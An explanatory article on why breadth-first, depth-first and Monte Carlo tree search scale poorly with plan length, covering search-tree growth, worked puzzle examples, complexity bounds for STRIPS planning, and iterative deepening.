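# Why breadth-first, depth-first and Monte Carlo tree search struggle with long plans

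## Planning as search, and how the search tree grows

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Most planning programs search for this sequence by trying out actions in a model of the world and continuing from the resulting situations until they reach one that meets the goal. Breadth-first and depth-first search go through the possible sequences systematically, while Monte Carlo tree search samples them and concentrates on those that have given good results so far. All three methods struggle with long plans because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

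### A small delivery problem

In a simple delivery problem, a truck has to take two packages to city C. There is a road between each pair of the three cities, A, B and C. The truck and package 1 start in A, and package 2 starts in B. A *state* is everything the planner represents about the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the truck's city and, for each package, either a city or "in the truck". It does not include fuel or traffic, so the planner cannot take them into account.

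The truck can drive to either of the other cities, load a package that is in the same city, or unload one that it carries. The *outcome model* specifies which state follows from an action. Here it is a handful of rules, each with a condition and an effect. For example, loading package 1 in A requires the truck and the package to be in A, and puts the package in the truck. In other problems the outcome model is a simulator or a world model, which is a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next.

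A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. One plan here is to load package 1, drive to B, load package 2, drive to C, and unload package 1 and then package 2. These six actions are the minimum, because each package must be loaded and unloaded and the truck must make at least two trips. *Optimal planning* asks for a shortest (or lowest-cost) plan. *Satisficing planning* accepts any valid plan, including one in which the truck first drives to C and back unnecessarily.

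The *search tree* starts from the initial state, where three actions are possible, so the first level has three nodes: the truck in A with package 1 on board, the truck empty in B, and the truck empty in C. From the first, the truck can unload package 1, drive to B or drive to C. From the second, it can load package 2, drive to A or drive to C. From the third, it can drive to A or B. The second level therefore has eight nodes. Three of them repeat the initial state, two repeat states from the first level, and only three are new.

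An *expansion* generates all the successors of one node and is the usual unit of search effort. The *branching factor*, b, is the average number of actions available in a state. In the delivery problem b is close to 3. The sixth level of the tree has 708 nodes, one for each possible sequence of six actions, and two of these sequences reach the goal.

The whole problem has only 48 states, though, since the truck can be in three places and each of the two packages in four. The *state graph* has one node for each state, however the truck and the packages got there. The search tree has one node for each action sequence, so a state that can be reached by a hundred sequences appears in it a hundred times. Edelkamp and Korf (1998) point out in *The Branching Factor of Regular Search Spaces* that the tree can be exponentially larger than the graph, and that it can be infinite when the graph is finite.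 The tree is infinite in this example because the truck can drive back and forth between A and B forever.

The *horizon* is the number of steps from the start to the goal, here six. The *lookahead depth* is the number of steps the planner examines before it acts or scores a state, and it is often much less than the horizon. Suppose a planner looks three actions ahead, counts the packages in C, and carries out the best sequence it finds. It loads package 1, drives to C and unloads, because no other sequence of three actions delivers anything. Delivering package 2 now takes four actions (drive to B, load, drive back, unload). When the planner looks three actions ahead again, every sequence that leaves package 1 alone gets the same score, so the scores don't favour fetching package 2. Even if the planner happens to fetch it directly, the deliveries take seven actions instead of six.

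### The size of the tree

If every state offers b actions, the tree has one node at the root, b at the first level, b² at the second, and b^d at depth d. The total is

S = 1 + b + b² + ... + b^d.

Multiplying S by b shifts every term one place along, so bS − S = b^(d+1) − 1 and S = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

| Depth d | Nodes for b = 3 | Nodes for b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 364 | 111,111 |
| 10 | 88,573 | 11,111,111,111 |
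| 20 | 5,230,176,601 | about 1.1 × 10^20 |

A program that generates a million nodes per second needs about an hour and a half to generate the full tree for b = 3 and d = 20, and about 3.5 million years for b = 10 at the same depth. A computer ten times as fast gets only one level deeper in the same time when b = 10, and about two levels deeper when b = 3. Most of the work is in the last level, which holds about nine tenths of all nodes when b = 10 and two thirds when b = 3.

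In real problems, the number of available actions rarely stays the same from state to state. To average it, Edelkamp and Korf take the ratio between the numbers of nodes at successive depths, which usually settles to a constant. Their simplest case is the sliding-tile puzzle with five tiles on a two-by-three board, where a move slides a tile into the empty square. Two moves are possible when the empty square is in a corner, and three otherwise. A plain average over the six squares gives 2.33, but the true figure is 2.41 because positions with more moves appear more often in the tree.

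A small change in the branching factor makes a large difference over a long plan. If the program never undoes the move it has just made, the branching factor of the five-tile puzzle falls from 2.414 to 1.353. This cuts the number of twenty-move sequences from roughly 45 million (2.414^20) to roughly 420 (1.353^20). On the Rubik's Cube, 18 twists are possible at every point, but leaving out redundant ones (two twists of the same face in a row, or opposite faces in both orders) reduces the branching factor to about 13.35.

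### A state space that no one writes down

A search program generates the states of a planning problem as it needs them, instead of starting from a full list. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) explains that the program needs only a procedure that generates the neighbours of a node and a test for whether a node is a goal. In the delivery problem, the rules for driving, loading and unloading are enough to produce any part of the graph on demand.

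This keeps the description of a problem short but hides how large the problem is. A set of v yes-or-no facts can describe up to 2^v states. The delivery problem needs 11 such facts (three for the truck's position and four for each package), which allow 2,048 combinations, but only 48 of them make sense. Helmert (2009), in *Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks*, gives a larger delivery example with two parcels, three cars and a train. Its 35 facts allow about 34 billion combinations, of which 11,616 are reachable from the start. A program that searches forward from the initial state never meets the impossible combinations, so only the reachable states matter.

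But each further package in the three-city problem also multiplies the number of reachable states by four, while adding only a couple of lines to the description. With 10 packages there are about 3.1 million states, and with 20 there are about 3.3 trillion. Röger and Keller (2018) note in *Computational Complexity of Planning* that breadth-first search takes time polynomial in the number of states, meaning that its time grows no faster than some fixed power of that number, but that the number of states is in general exponential in the size of the problem description. Whether a cleverer method could always avoid this is a question for complexity theory, and the answer is most probably no.

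Röger and Keller also use the number of states to limit how long a plan needs to be. A plan never has to visit a state twice, so any solvable problem with v facts has a plan of at most 2^v − 1 actions. Some quite simple problems do have plans whose length grows exponentially with the size of the description.

### Long plans that are easy to find

The standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on one peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole stack to another peg, moving one top disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 must be stacked on the third peg, and afterwards they must move again, on top of it. So the shortest solution for n discs takes twice as many moves as the one for n − 1 discs, plus one, which comes to 2^n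 − 1. Ten discs need 1,023 moves.

In almost every position three moves are legal, because the smallest disc can go to either of the other pegs and one move is possible between the two pegs that do not hold it. The tree of all sequences of 1,023 moves therefore has about 3^1023, or 10^488, nodes at its last level. Moving the same disc twice in a row wastes a move, so the program can leave out those sequences. The smallest disc then has to move at every other step, with two choices each time, which still leaves 2^512 sequences, or about 10^154.

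The state graph is tiny by comparison. Each disc is on one of three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order within each stack, so ten discs have 3^10 = 59,049 states. (*The number of moves of the largest disc in shortest paths on Hanoi graphs* (Aumann, Götz and colleagues, 2014) covers the general case, p^n states for n discs on p pegs.) A search that records the states it has reached, and drops any sequence that leads back to one of them, expands at most 59,049 states and tries at most 177,144 moves. At a million moves per second, that takes less than a fifth of a second.

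Recognising repeated states also becomes impractical as discs are added, since twenty discs already give 3.5 billion states to record. The puzzle is easy at any size because a rule solves it. The smallest disc moves at every other step, always round the pegs in the same direction, and the move in between is forced.

The distinction came up in a dispute about language models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the number of discs in the Tower of Hanoi to control how difficult the puzzle was for such models. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, and gave the Tower of Hanoi a branching factor of 1. That is wrong as a count of legal moves, but right for a player who has the rule. Lawsen contrasted it with Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of labelled blocks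 one block at a time. Solutions to Blocks World grow only in proportion to the number of blocks, but finding a shortest one is much harder than following the Hanoi rule.

The same contrast appears within the Hanoi family. With a fourth peg, ten discs need only 49 moves instead of 1,023, but the state graph is nearly eighteen times as large. Aumann and colleagues, who wanted shortest paths between arbitrary positions, had to use exhaustive search because no known efficient method had been proved correct. The Rubik's Cube is a more extreme case, with about 10^19 states according to a comparison in the University of Alberta's *Sokoban* (1999), though no position needs more than 20 moves to solve. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes round a warehouse, has both long solutions, typically 260 steps, and a very large state space, with about 10^98 states.

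### What the cost depends on

How much computation a search needs depends on the number of distinct states, the quality of the planner's guidance, and the accuracy of the outcome model. Longer plans make search harder through all three, by an amount that varies from problem to problem.

Guidance can come from a *heuristic*, which estimates the remaining distance or cost from a state to the goal; a *value function*, which estimates the total reward still to come and is often learned; or a *policy*, which gives each action in a state a probability of being chosen. The Hanoi rule is a perfect policy, and a planner that follows it expands only 1,023 nodes. To measure imperfect guidance, one can solve the tree formula for the branching factor, given the number of nodes. Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025), in *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, did this for the Soma Cube, a puzzle in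 which seven pieces must fill a cube. They counted the nodes each solver generated and calculated the constant branching factor that would give a tree of that size with six levels below the root. For example, a solver that generates 1,093 nodes has an effective branching factor of 3, while 127 nodes gives a factor of 2.

Their solvers improved most when they abandoned positions with holes too small for any piece, and when they used a stored table of partial assemblies, each sorted by whether it led to a solution or a dead end. But the table had to be built in advance, which took longer the more assemblies it held.

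All the counts above assume that the outcome model is right. If each predicted step is wrong with a small probability ε, independently of the others, a plan of L steps is free of error with probability (1 − ε)^L. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin, et al., 2026) applies this formula to neural networks that predict the next state of a puzzle. With ε = 0.001, the six-step delivery plan is free of error 99.4% of the time, and the 1,023-move plan for the ten-disc tower only 36% of the time.

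Mannem and colleagues also use the formula to explain why their best network solved the Tower of Hanoi with one disc but never with two. That seems doubtful, because two discs take only three moves, and a small error rate has little effect over so few. More likely, the network had not learned the rules of the puzzle. The formula fits better when a model is nearly right and the planner commits to a long sequence of moves without checking the real state along the way.

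## What no search method can avoid in the worst case

How much of the search tree a planner can leave out depends on its access to the outcome model. A simulator returns only the next state and the reward for each action the planner submits. Written rules, like those of the delivery problem, let the planner reason before it tries any action, for example by working backwards from the goal. With only a simulator, a planner provably needs at least a number of steps that is exponential in the horizon. For a planner that can read the rules, the limits depend mostly on unproved assumptions about computation, two of which turned out to be false in October 2026.

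### Planning with only a simulator

A combination lock with T dials and A positions on each dial has A^T combinations. If it opens only on the right one and gives no sign of progress before that, nobody can do better than try them one by one. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) turned this idea into a theorem in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. In their setting, every attempt starts from the same state and takes T simulated steps, with A actions to choose from at each step, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. The theorem is about how many simulated steps an algorithm needs to have at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, which here amounts to a best sequence of actions.

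For every algorithm, there is a problem on which it needs at least

T(⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1)

steps, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number. In the hard problem, as with the lock, a single sequence earns a reward, so a failed attempt rules out only itself. After k different failures the algorithm can still guess among the remaining sequences, which makes its overall chance of ending with the right one (k + 1)/A^T. That reaches one half only when k is at least A^T/2 − 1. The bound is almost exact, because an algorithm that tries a random half of all sequences and keeps the best needs no more than T⌈A^T/2⌉ steps on any problem.

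By the theorem, the worst case is between 9 and 12 steps with two actions and a horizon of three. With three actions and a horizon of 20, it is about 35 billion steps, or nearly ten hours at a million steps per second. With ten actions and the same horizon, it is 10^21 steps, or about 32 million years at that speed.

The bound applies to every method, whether it searches systematically, samples like Monte Carlo tree search or uses a trained neural network. A network that happens to favour the right combination will open that lock quickly but do badly on locks with other combinations. If the simulator lets the planner save a state and return to it, the planner has to simulate a beginning shared by several plans only once. This removes most of the factor T, but the planner still has to take about A^T/2 different last steps.

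A problem can reach the exponential minimum only if its number of states is also exponential in the horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, R-MAX, that needs at most S·A·T steps in a deterministic problem with S states. Suppose that each correct dial on a 20-dial lock with three positions per dial drew back a visible bolt, and that a wrong one jammed the lock until the next attempt. The lock would then have 22 states (0 to 20 open bolts, and jammed), and R-MAX would need at most 1,320 steps instead of 35 billion. For the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, S·A·T is about 181 million, compared with some 10^488 sequences of moves.

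### Planning with the rules in hand

If the rules include the line "the lock opens on 3-1-2", a planner that can read them doesn't need to search. But rules can also determine the answer without making it easy to find. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses how hard finding a plan can be in STRIPS, a simple and influential planning language. In its basic form, a state is a list of yes-or-no facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true or false beforehand, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. The delivery problem fits this form.

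Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem description, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, because a fast program can translate every other problem in the class into it.

Bylander used a recursive procedure to show that planning belongs to PSPACE. The procedure checks whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state X to state Y by trying every possible state Z as a midpoint and checking whether N/2 steps are enough to get from X to Z, and another N/2 from Z to Y. It checks each half the same way until only single actions remain. With 100 facts, a plan never needs more than 2^100 − 1 steps, so 100 halvings are enough. The procedure stores three 100-bit states at each level, about 4 kilobytes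 in all.

The drawback is that this method can take much longer. For the delivery problem, which has 11 facts, it tries up to 2,048 candidates for Z at each of 11 levels, with two checks per candidate, or about 5 × 10^39 checks in the worst case. A search that records the states it has reached needs at most 48 expansions.

Bylander showed that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE by translating the computations of a Turing machine into planning problems. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. Each instruction becomes a separate action for each square of the tape. The action's preconditions are that the machine is at that square, in the right internal state, and reading the right symbol. Its effects are the new symbol, state and position. A table of 20 instructions and a tape of 1,000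 squares give about 20,000 actions. The goal is for the machine to stop and accept its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine would do so.

A planner that always answered in polynomial time could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. Hardly any complexity theorists believe this is possible, but nobody has ruled it out. Such a planner would also settle whether P equals NP (whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check). That question was still open in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity.

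Bylander's result holds for every style of planner, including those that work hierarchically or reuse old plans. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects.

### Plans of exponential length

Some planning problems take exponential time simply because the answer is so long. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, give a binary counter as an example. The facts are the digits of a binary number, all 0 at the start. Action a_i changes digit i from 0 to 1 and resets all the lower digits to 0, on condition that the lower digits are all 1. This is how one adds 1 to a binary number. To count from 0 to 16 with five digits, the plan is

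a1, a2, a1, a3, a1, a2, a1, a4, a1, a2, a1, a3, a1, a2, a1, a5.

The actions follow the same order as the disc moves in the Tower of Hanoi. If the goal is for all n digits to be 1, the only plan has 2^n − 1 actions. Exactly one action is possible in every state, so the search involves no choice, but a 50-digit counter still needs about 10^15 actions. Any planner that lists them at a million per second will take more than 35 years.

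This limit applies to producing a plan, but deciding whether one exists can be much easier. Bäckström and Jonsson mention a restricted class of problems, known as 3S, for which a polynomial-time test determines whether there is a plan, even though the shortest plans can be exponentially long. For problems in this class, the plan also has a short description.

### Planning when the plans are short

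Most practical problems have much shorter plans. In the delivery problem, a truck that delivers the packages one at a time needs at most four actions for each (drive, load, drive, unload), so 20 packages take at most 80 actions. When plan length has a polynomial limit, planning belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. It checks a plan by replaying it, testing each action's preconditions and applying its effects.

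Allowing only actions that never make a fact false guarantees short plans. Every useful action then makes at least one more fact true, so a shortest plan has no more actions than there are facts. Bylander proved that this restricted form of planning is still NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. Some actions may require a fact to be false, so the planner has to choose which facts to make true without blocking actions it needs later.

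For some classes of planning problems, nobody knows whether short plans always exist. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies actions with one precondition and one effect. Planning is PSPACE-complete when actions have two preconditions and one effect, but it is unknown whether the single-precondition version is in NP. A computer search showed that with five facts a shortest plan never has more than 29 actions, out of a conceivable 31. With six facts the maximum is 39 out of 63, which took about two weeks to compute. In the larger problem families tabulated in the paper, the longest shortest plan for 16 facts has 176 actions, far below the ceiling of 65,535. These results suggest but do not prove that the plans stay polynomially short, which would put the class in NP.

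### Running times and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

PSPACE-completeness makes a polynomial-time planner very unlikely, but it does not determine how fast the running time grows. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2017) gives explicit bounds. If the number of actions available in each state grows only polynomially, as it does in most natural problems, a planner can build the whole state graph for v yes-or-no facts and find a cheapest path through it in about 2^v time (more precisely, 2^((1+ε)v) times a polynomial, for any ε > 0). With 30 facts, the graph has about a billion states. The usual estimate for tree search, b^d, is not useful here because the plan length d can also be about a billion.

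Bäckström and Jonsson argued, by relating planning to 3-SAT, that no method is much faster than 2^v on every problem. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x5 is true". Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2^n attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, no algorithm is much faster than 2^n in the worst case once the clauses can be longer.

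In the translation from 3-SAT to planning, each variable becomes two facts, "set to true" and "set to false", each with an action that establishes it and is possible only if the other fact does not hold. Each clause becomes a fact, "satisfied", with three actions that establish it, one for each way of satisfying the clause. The goal is to make all the clause facts true. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a planning problem with 600 facts and 1,400 actions, and if the formula has a solution, there is a plan of at most 500 actions. Since the number of facts is proportional to the size of the formula, a planner with subexponential running time would also solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, contrary to the hypothesis. From the strong form of the hypothesis, Bäckström and Jonsson derived that no planner can run in 2^((1−ε)v) time, even if every action changes only one fact, which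 made 2^v look essentially optimal.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm, found by one of their AI models, that refutes the hypothesis. The two companies worked independently, and both results come with formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

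2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it falls below cn for every positive constant c. The algorithm also works for longer clauses, so it refutes the strong form too. The other algorithm is in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A Claude model found its core on 16 October without human input.

Bäckström and Jonsson's lower bounds based on the two hypotheses have therefore lost their support. They could still be true, as Fortnow points out for such consequences in general, but nobody now has a good argument that planning needs about 2^v time. Another of Bäckström and Jonsson's bounds depends on neither hypothesis. If a planner could find plans within a given length in much less than 2^(v/2) time, even where each action has at most one positive precondition, it would also colour graphs faster than any algorithm known in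 2017.

The refutation does not provide a faster planner either, because the translation turns 3-SAT formulas into planning problems, whereas a planner using the new algorithm would have to turn its problem into a formula. This is possible for plans of at most L steps, but the formula needs a separate variable for each fact at each step. A problem with 100 facts and 50 steps gives at least 5,000 variables, and an algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables need not be faster than a search through 2^100 states. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, for which the new algorithm brings no improvement because the translation into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

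Even for 3-SAT, the speed-up is purely theoretical. For a million variables, n log log n / √log n is about 0.97n (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the unknown constant). Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* from the algorithm's parameters that it tries all possibilities on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could ever store an input large enough to benefit.

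Complexity theorists may settle on a weaker assumption. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) time. Under that assumption, the translation above would still rule out planners that run in 2^(v^c′) time, for some smaller exponent c′. The exponent shrinks because a formula with n variables can have on the order of n³ clauses, and each clause adds a fact. The refutation does not affect PSPACE-completeness, the exponentially long plans or the simulator bound, because none of them depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

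### Worst cases and typical problems

A worst-case result establishes that some problems in a class are hard, but not how many. Bylander noted that heuristic methods are a valid approach when it is enough to solve most cases. Difficulty also depends heavily on the details of the problem. A slightly modified form of the Blocks World puzzle belongs to one of the few classes for which Bylander found a polynomial algorithm. The planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding a shortest plan for the same problem, however, is NP-hard.

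3-SAT is similar. Practical programs for it use conflict-driven clause learning, which makes tentative choices and, when they lead to a contradiction, adds a clause that prevents the same mistake. This method takes exponential time in the worst case, but it often handles large formulas from real applications. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat clause learning in practice.

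Laidlaw and colleagues tested how common the worst case is in simulators. They collected 155 deterministic problems from standard benchmarks, mostly video games and grid worlds, with horizons of 10 to 200 steps and 3 to 18 actions. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that explores largely at random, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of them. Under the theorem, even a problem with three actions and a horizon of 20 could have needed 35 billion steps. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gap by an "effective horizon", roughly the number of steps that a planner must search exhaustively before random continuations are enough to identify the best action. In most of these problems, it is much shorter than the full horizon.

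## Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search and depth-first search are the two simplest ways to go through a search tree. Both use only the outcome model and a test for goals, without a heuristic, a value function or a policy. They each keep a list of nodes they have generated but not yet expanded. Breadth-first search takes the oldest node from its list next, so the list is a queue, while depth-first search takes the newest, so its list is a stack.

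### Both algorithms on a small tree

Suppose the initial state, node 1, has two successors, nodes 2 and 3. Node 2 leads to nodes 4 and 5, node 3 leads to nodes 6 and 7, and node 5 leads to node 8. The other nodes have no successors, and nodes 6 and 8 are goals. At each step, the program takes the node at the front of its list, stops if that node is a goal, and otherwise adds the node's successors to the list. Breadth-first search adds them at the back, and depth-first search adds them at the front.

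| Step | Breadth-first takes | Queue afterwards | Depth-first takes | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1 | | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 4, 5, 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 5, 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 8, 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6, 7, 8 | 8 (goal) | 3 |
| 6 | 6 (goal) | 7, 8 | | |

Breadth-first search finds the plan 1–3–6, with two actions. Depth-first search finishes a step earlier, but its plan, 1–2–5–8, has three actions. It never expands node 3, which has a goal directly below it.

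Breadth-first search finishes each level before it starts the next, so the first goal it takes from the queue is at the smallest possible depth. It is also complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, as long as each state has finitely many actions. If actions have different costs, a shortest plan may not have the lowest total cost. Dijkstra's algorithm addresses this by taking the node with the lowest total cost so far instead of the oldest one.

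Depth-first search does not guarantee a shortest plan, and it is complete only if the tree is finite. In the delivery problem, a depth-first search that always tries driving first, and prefers A and B to C, sends the truck from A to B and back forever without loading a package. If no plan exists, breadth-first search also runs forever on this infinite tree, unless it recognises states it has already reached.

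### Why memory runs out before time

The following table assumes ten actions in every state, a program that generates a million nodes per second, and 1,000 bytes of memory per node. The times are for generating the whole tree down to the given depth, which is the worst case. The last column is for a depth-first search limited to that depth.

| Depth | Nodes | Time | Memory, breadth-first | Memory, depth-first |
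|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11,111 | 0.01 seconds | 11 megabytes | 37 kilobytes |
| 6 | 1.1 million | 1.1 seconds | 1.1 gigabytes | 55 kilobytes |
| 8 | 111 million | 2 minutes | 111 gigabytes | 73 kilobytes |
| 10 | 11 billion | 3 hours | 11 terabytes | 91 kilobytes |
| 12 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 1.1 petabytes | 109 kilobytes |
| 14 | 111 trillion | 3.5 years | 111 petabytes | 127 kilobytes |

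Many people would wait 13 days to solve an important problem, but hardly anyone has 1.1 petabytes of memory. At these rates, breadth-first search uses a gigabyte every second, so it fills 128 gigabytes in about two minutes, soon after finishing the eighth level. Ten times the memory gets it only one level further. Deleting older nodes would free little memory, because the search needs the whole latest level to generate the next one, and that level holds nine tenths of all the nodes.

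Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, calculated that breadth-first search would fill the memory of a computer of the time in one minute if it generated a million states per minute and stored each in one word. He called the memory requirement the algorithm's most critical drawback.

### Depth-first search and the choice of a depth limit

Depth-first search needs little memory because it stores only the current path and the untried alternatives along it, and it can discard each branch after searching it. Each expansion removes one node from the stack and adds ten, so the stack grows by nine nodes per level, to 109 nodes at depth 12.

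The drawback of depth-first search is that the program commits to its first choices. To keep it from following an endless path, the programmer sets a depth limit, at which it turns back. With a limit of 12 and ten actions per state, the part of the tree below the first action has 111 billion nodes. If that action was a mistake, the program takes about 31 hours to try the second. With a limit of 20, it takes about 350,000 years, even if the second action leads to a goal two steps later.

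A limit that is too low makes the program miss every plan. With a limit of five actions, the program finds no plan for the delivery problem, and this failure doesn't show whether the problem is unsolvable or the limit was too low. A limit that is too high wastes time and may produce a plan that is longer than necessary. If nothing else is known about the problem, the lowest safe limit is one less than the number of states, since a shortest plan never visits a state twice. For the delivery problem's 48 states, that is 47 actions, and there are more than 10^24 sequences of that length.

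Some problems have a fixed solution length. Every solution of the Soma Cube places exactly seven pieces, so the search never needs to go deeper than seven placements. Depth-first search works well on such problems, especially if it can detect dead ends early.

### Iterative deepening

Iterative deepening removes the need to guess a depth limit. The program runs a depth-first search with a limit of one, then starts over with a limit of two, then three, and so on until it finds a goal. Since it finishes the search at each limit before trying the next, the first plan it finds is a shortest one. It never stores more than a single depth-first search does.

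Starting again each time looks wasteful, but the repeated work is small. When the goal is at depth d, the program generates the nodes at depth d once, those at depth d − 1 twice, those at depth d − 2 three times, and so on. Leaving out the root, the total is

b^d + 2b^(d−1) + 3b^(d−2) + ... + d·b.

With x = 1/b, this equals b^d (1 + 2x + 3x² + ... + d·x^(d−1)). If the series in brackets were infinite, it would be the square of 1 + x + x² + ..., because squaring that series produces each power x^k in k + 1 ways. The sum of 1 + x + x² + ... is 1/(1 − x), so iterative deepening generates at most b^d/(1 − 1/b)² nodes. Breadth-first search generates about b^d/(1 − 1/b), so iterative deepening generates at most about b/(b − 1) times as many nodes.

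With a branching factor of 10, iterative deepening generates about 11% more nodes than breadth-first search. Down to depth 5, for example, it generates 123,450 nodes and breadth-first search generates 111,110. With a branching factor of 2, it generates about twice as many nodes as breadth-first search, and with the five-tile puzzle's branching factor of 1.353, it generates nearly four times as many. In the delivery problem, it generates 1,526 nodes down to depth 6, compared with 1,039 for breadth-first search.

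At b = 10 and depth 12, iterative deepening takes about 14 days and 109 kilobytes, compared with 13 days and 1.1 petabytes for breadth-first search. This solves the memory problem, but the search time still grows tenfold with each further level, reaching 3.9 years at depth 14.

Korf proved that no unguided tree search can improve on iterative deepening by more than a constant factor in time, memory or plan length. The search must check all b^d nodes at depth d, because any one of them might be the only goal. A program that runs for b^d steps without repeating itself must pass through b^d different internal configurations. Distinguishing them takes about d·log b bits of memory, which grows in proportion to the depth.

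He also applied the idea to A*, an algorithm that uses a heuristic to choose which node to expand next but, like breadth-first search, stores every node it generates. He tested both versions on 100 random positions of the 15-puzzle, which has fifteen sliding tiles on a four-by-four board. A* solved none of them because it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 nodes. The iterative-deepening version solved all 100, with a median time of 30 minutes and an average solution length of 53 moves.

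### Repeated states

The calculations so far treat every node as a new state. A program can save a great deal of work by keeping a table of the states it has reached and ignoring any successor already in it. Breadth-first search still finds a shortest plan, because it first reaches each state by a shortest route. The tree for the delivery problem has 1,040 nodes down to depth 6, but only 39 different states lie within six actions of the start.

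Depth-first search and iterative deepening, in their plain form, have no such table, so they follow every path to a state separately. Korf illustrates this with a graph that has few states but exponentially many paths. If each state has two actions that both lead to the same next state, a breadth-first search with a table handles 31 states over 30 steps. A depth-first search goes through more than two billion nodes, which takes about 36 minutes at a million nodes per second.

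A depth-first search can compare each new state with only those on the current path. This stops the delivery truck from driving back and forth forever and needs almost no extra memory, but it doesn't help with Korf's graph, where no path ever returns to an earlier state. The search can instead keep a full table of visited states, though it then loses its main advantage, low memory use. If the search has a depth limit, the table must also record how deep each state was. Otherwise, the program may first reach a state by a long detour, with too few steps left to get to the goal, and then ignore that state when it finds a shorter route there.

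Detection works only if the program can recognize that two states are the same. If the delivery problem included the truck's fuel, which falls with every trip, driving to B and back would never return the truck to the same state. To rule out the round trip, the planner would have to work out that having less fuel is never an advantage.

In larger problems, the table becomes too large to store. For the delivery problem with 20 packages, it would take 3.3 petabytes at 1,000 bytes per state. A compact encoding can reduce this by a large factor, but adding a few more packages cancels the gain.

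### Where depth-first search needs little memory

Depth-first search uses memory proportional to its depth, so it needs little memory only if the plans are short. On the 50-digit binary counter, it would have to store a path of about 10^15 actions. It can search in polynomial memory only with a guarantee that plans stay short.

If no action ever makes a fact false, a shortest plan has no more actions than there are facts, so the program can use the number of facts, v, as its depth limit. Bäckström and Jonsson proved that depth-first search with this limit and two pruning rules finds a lowest-cost plan in polynomial memory. The program skips actions that change nothing, and if several actions lead from one state to the same next state, it keeps only the one with the lowest cost.

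The usual estimate of the running time, b^v, is very large when there are many actions. Bäckström and Jonsson found a limit that does not depend on b. Along any branch of the tree, each action adds a group of new facts, and no two branches add the same groups in the same order. The number of branches is therefore at most the number of ways to divide v facts into ordered groups. Three facts allow 13 ways: six that add them one at a time, six that add two together and one separately, and one that adds all three at once. Ten facts allow about 102 million. If preconditions never require a fact to be false, and the aim is a shortest plan, the limit falls to v!, which is 3.6 million for ten facts.

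But ten facts have only 1,024 possible states, so a search with a table would finish far sooner. Bäckström and Jonsson say their time limit is much worse than that of Dijkstra's algorithm, and they recommend depth-first search for cases where memory is very scarce. Unlike most of their lower bounds on running time, these two results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### How far exhaustive search has gone

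The 15-puzzle has 16!/2 solvable positions, or about 10.5 trillion. Korf and Schultze (2005) completed the first breadth-first search of all of them in *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search*. They estimated that a depth-first search to the average solution depth of 53 moves would generate 2.5 × 10^17 nodes, about 24,000 times the number of positions.

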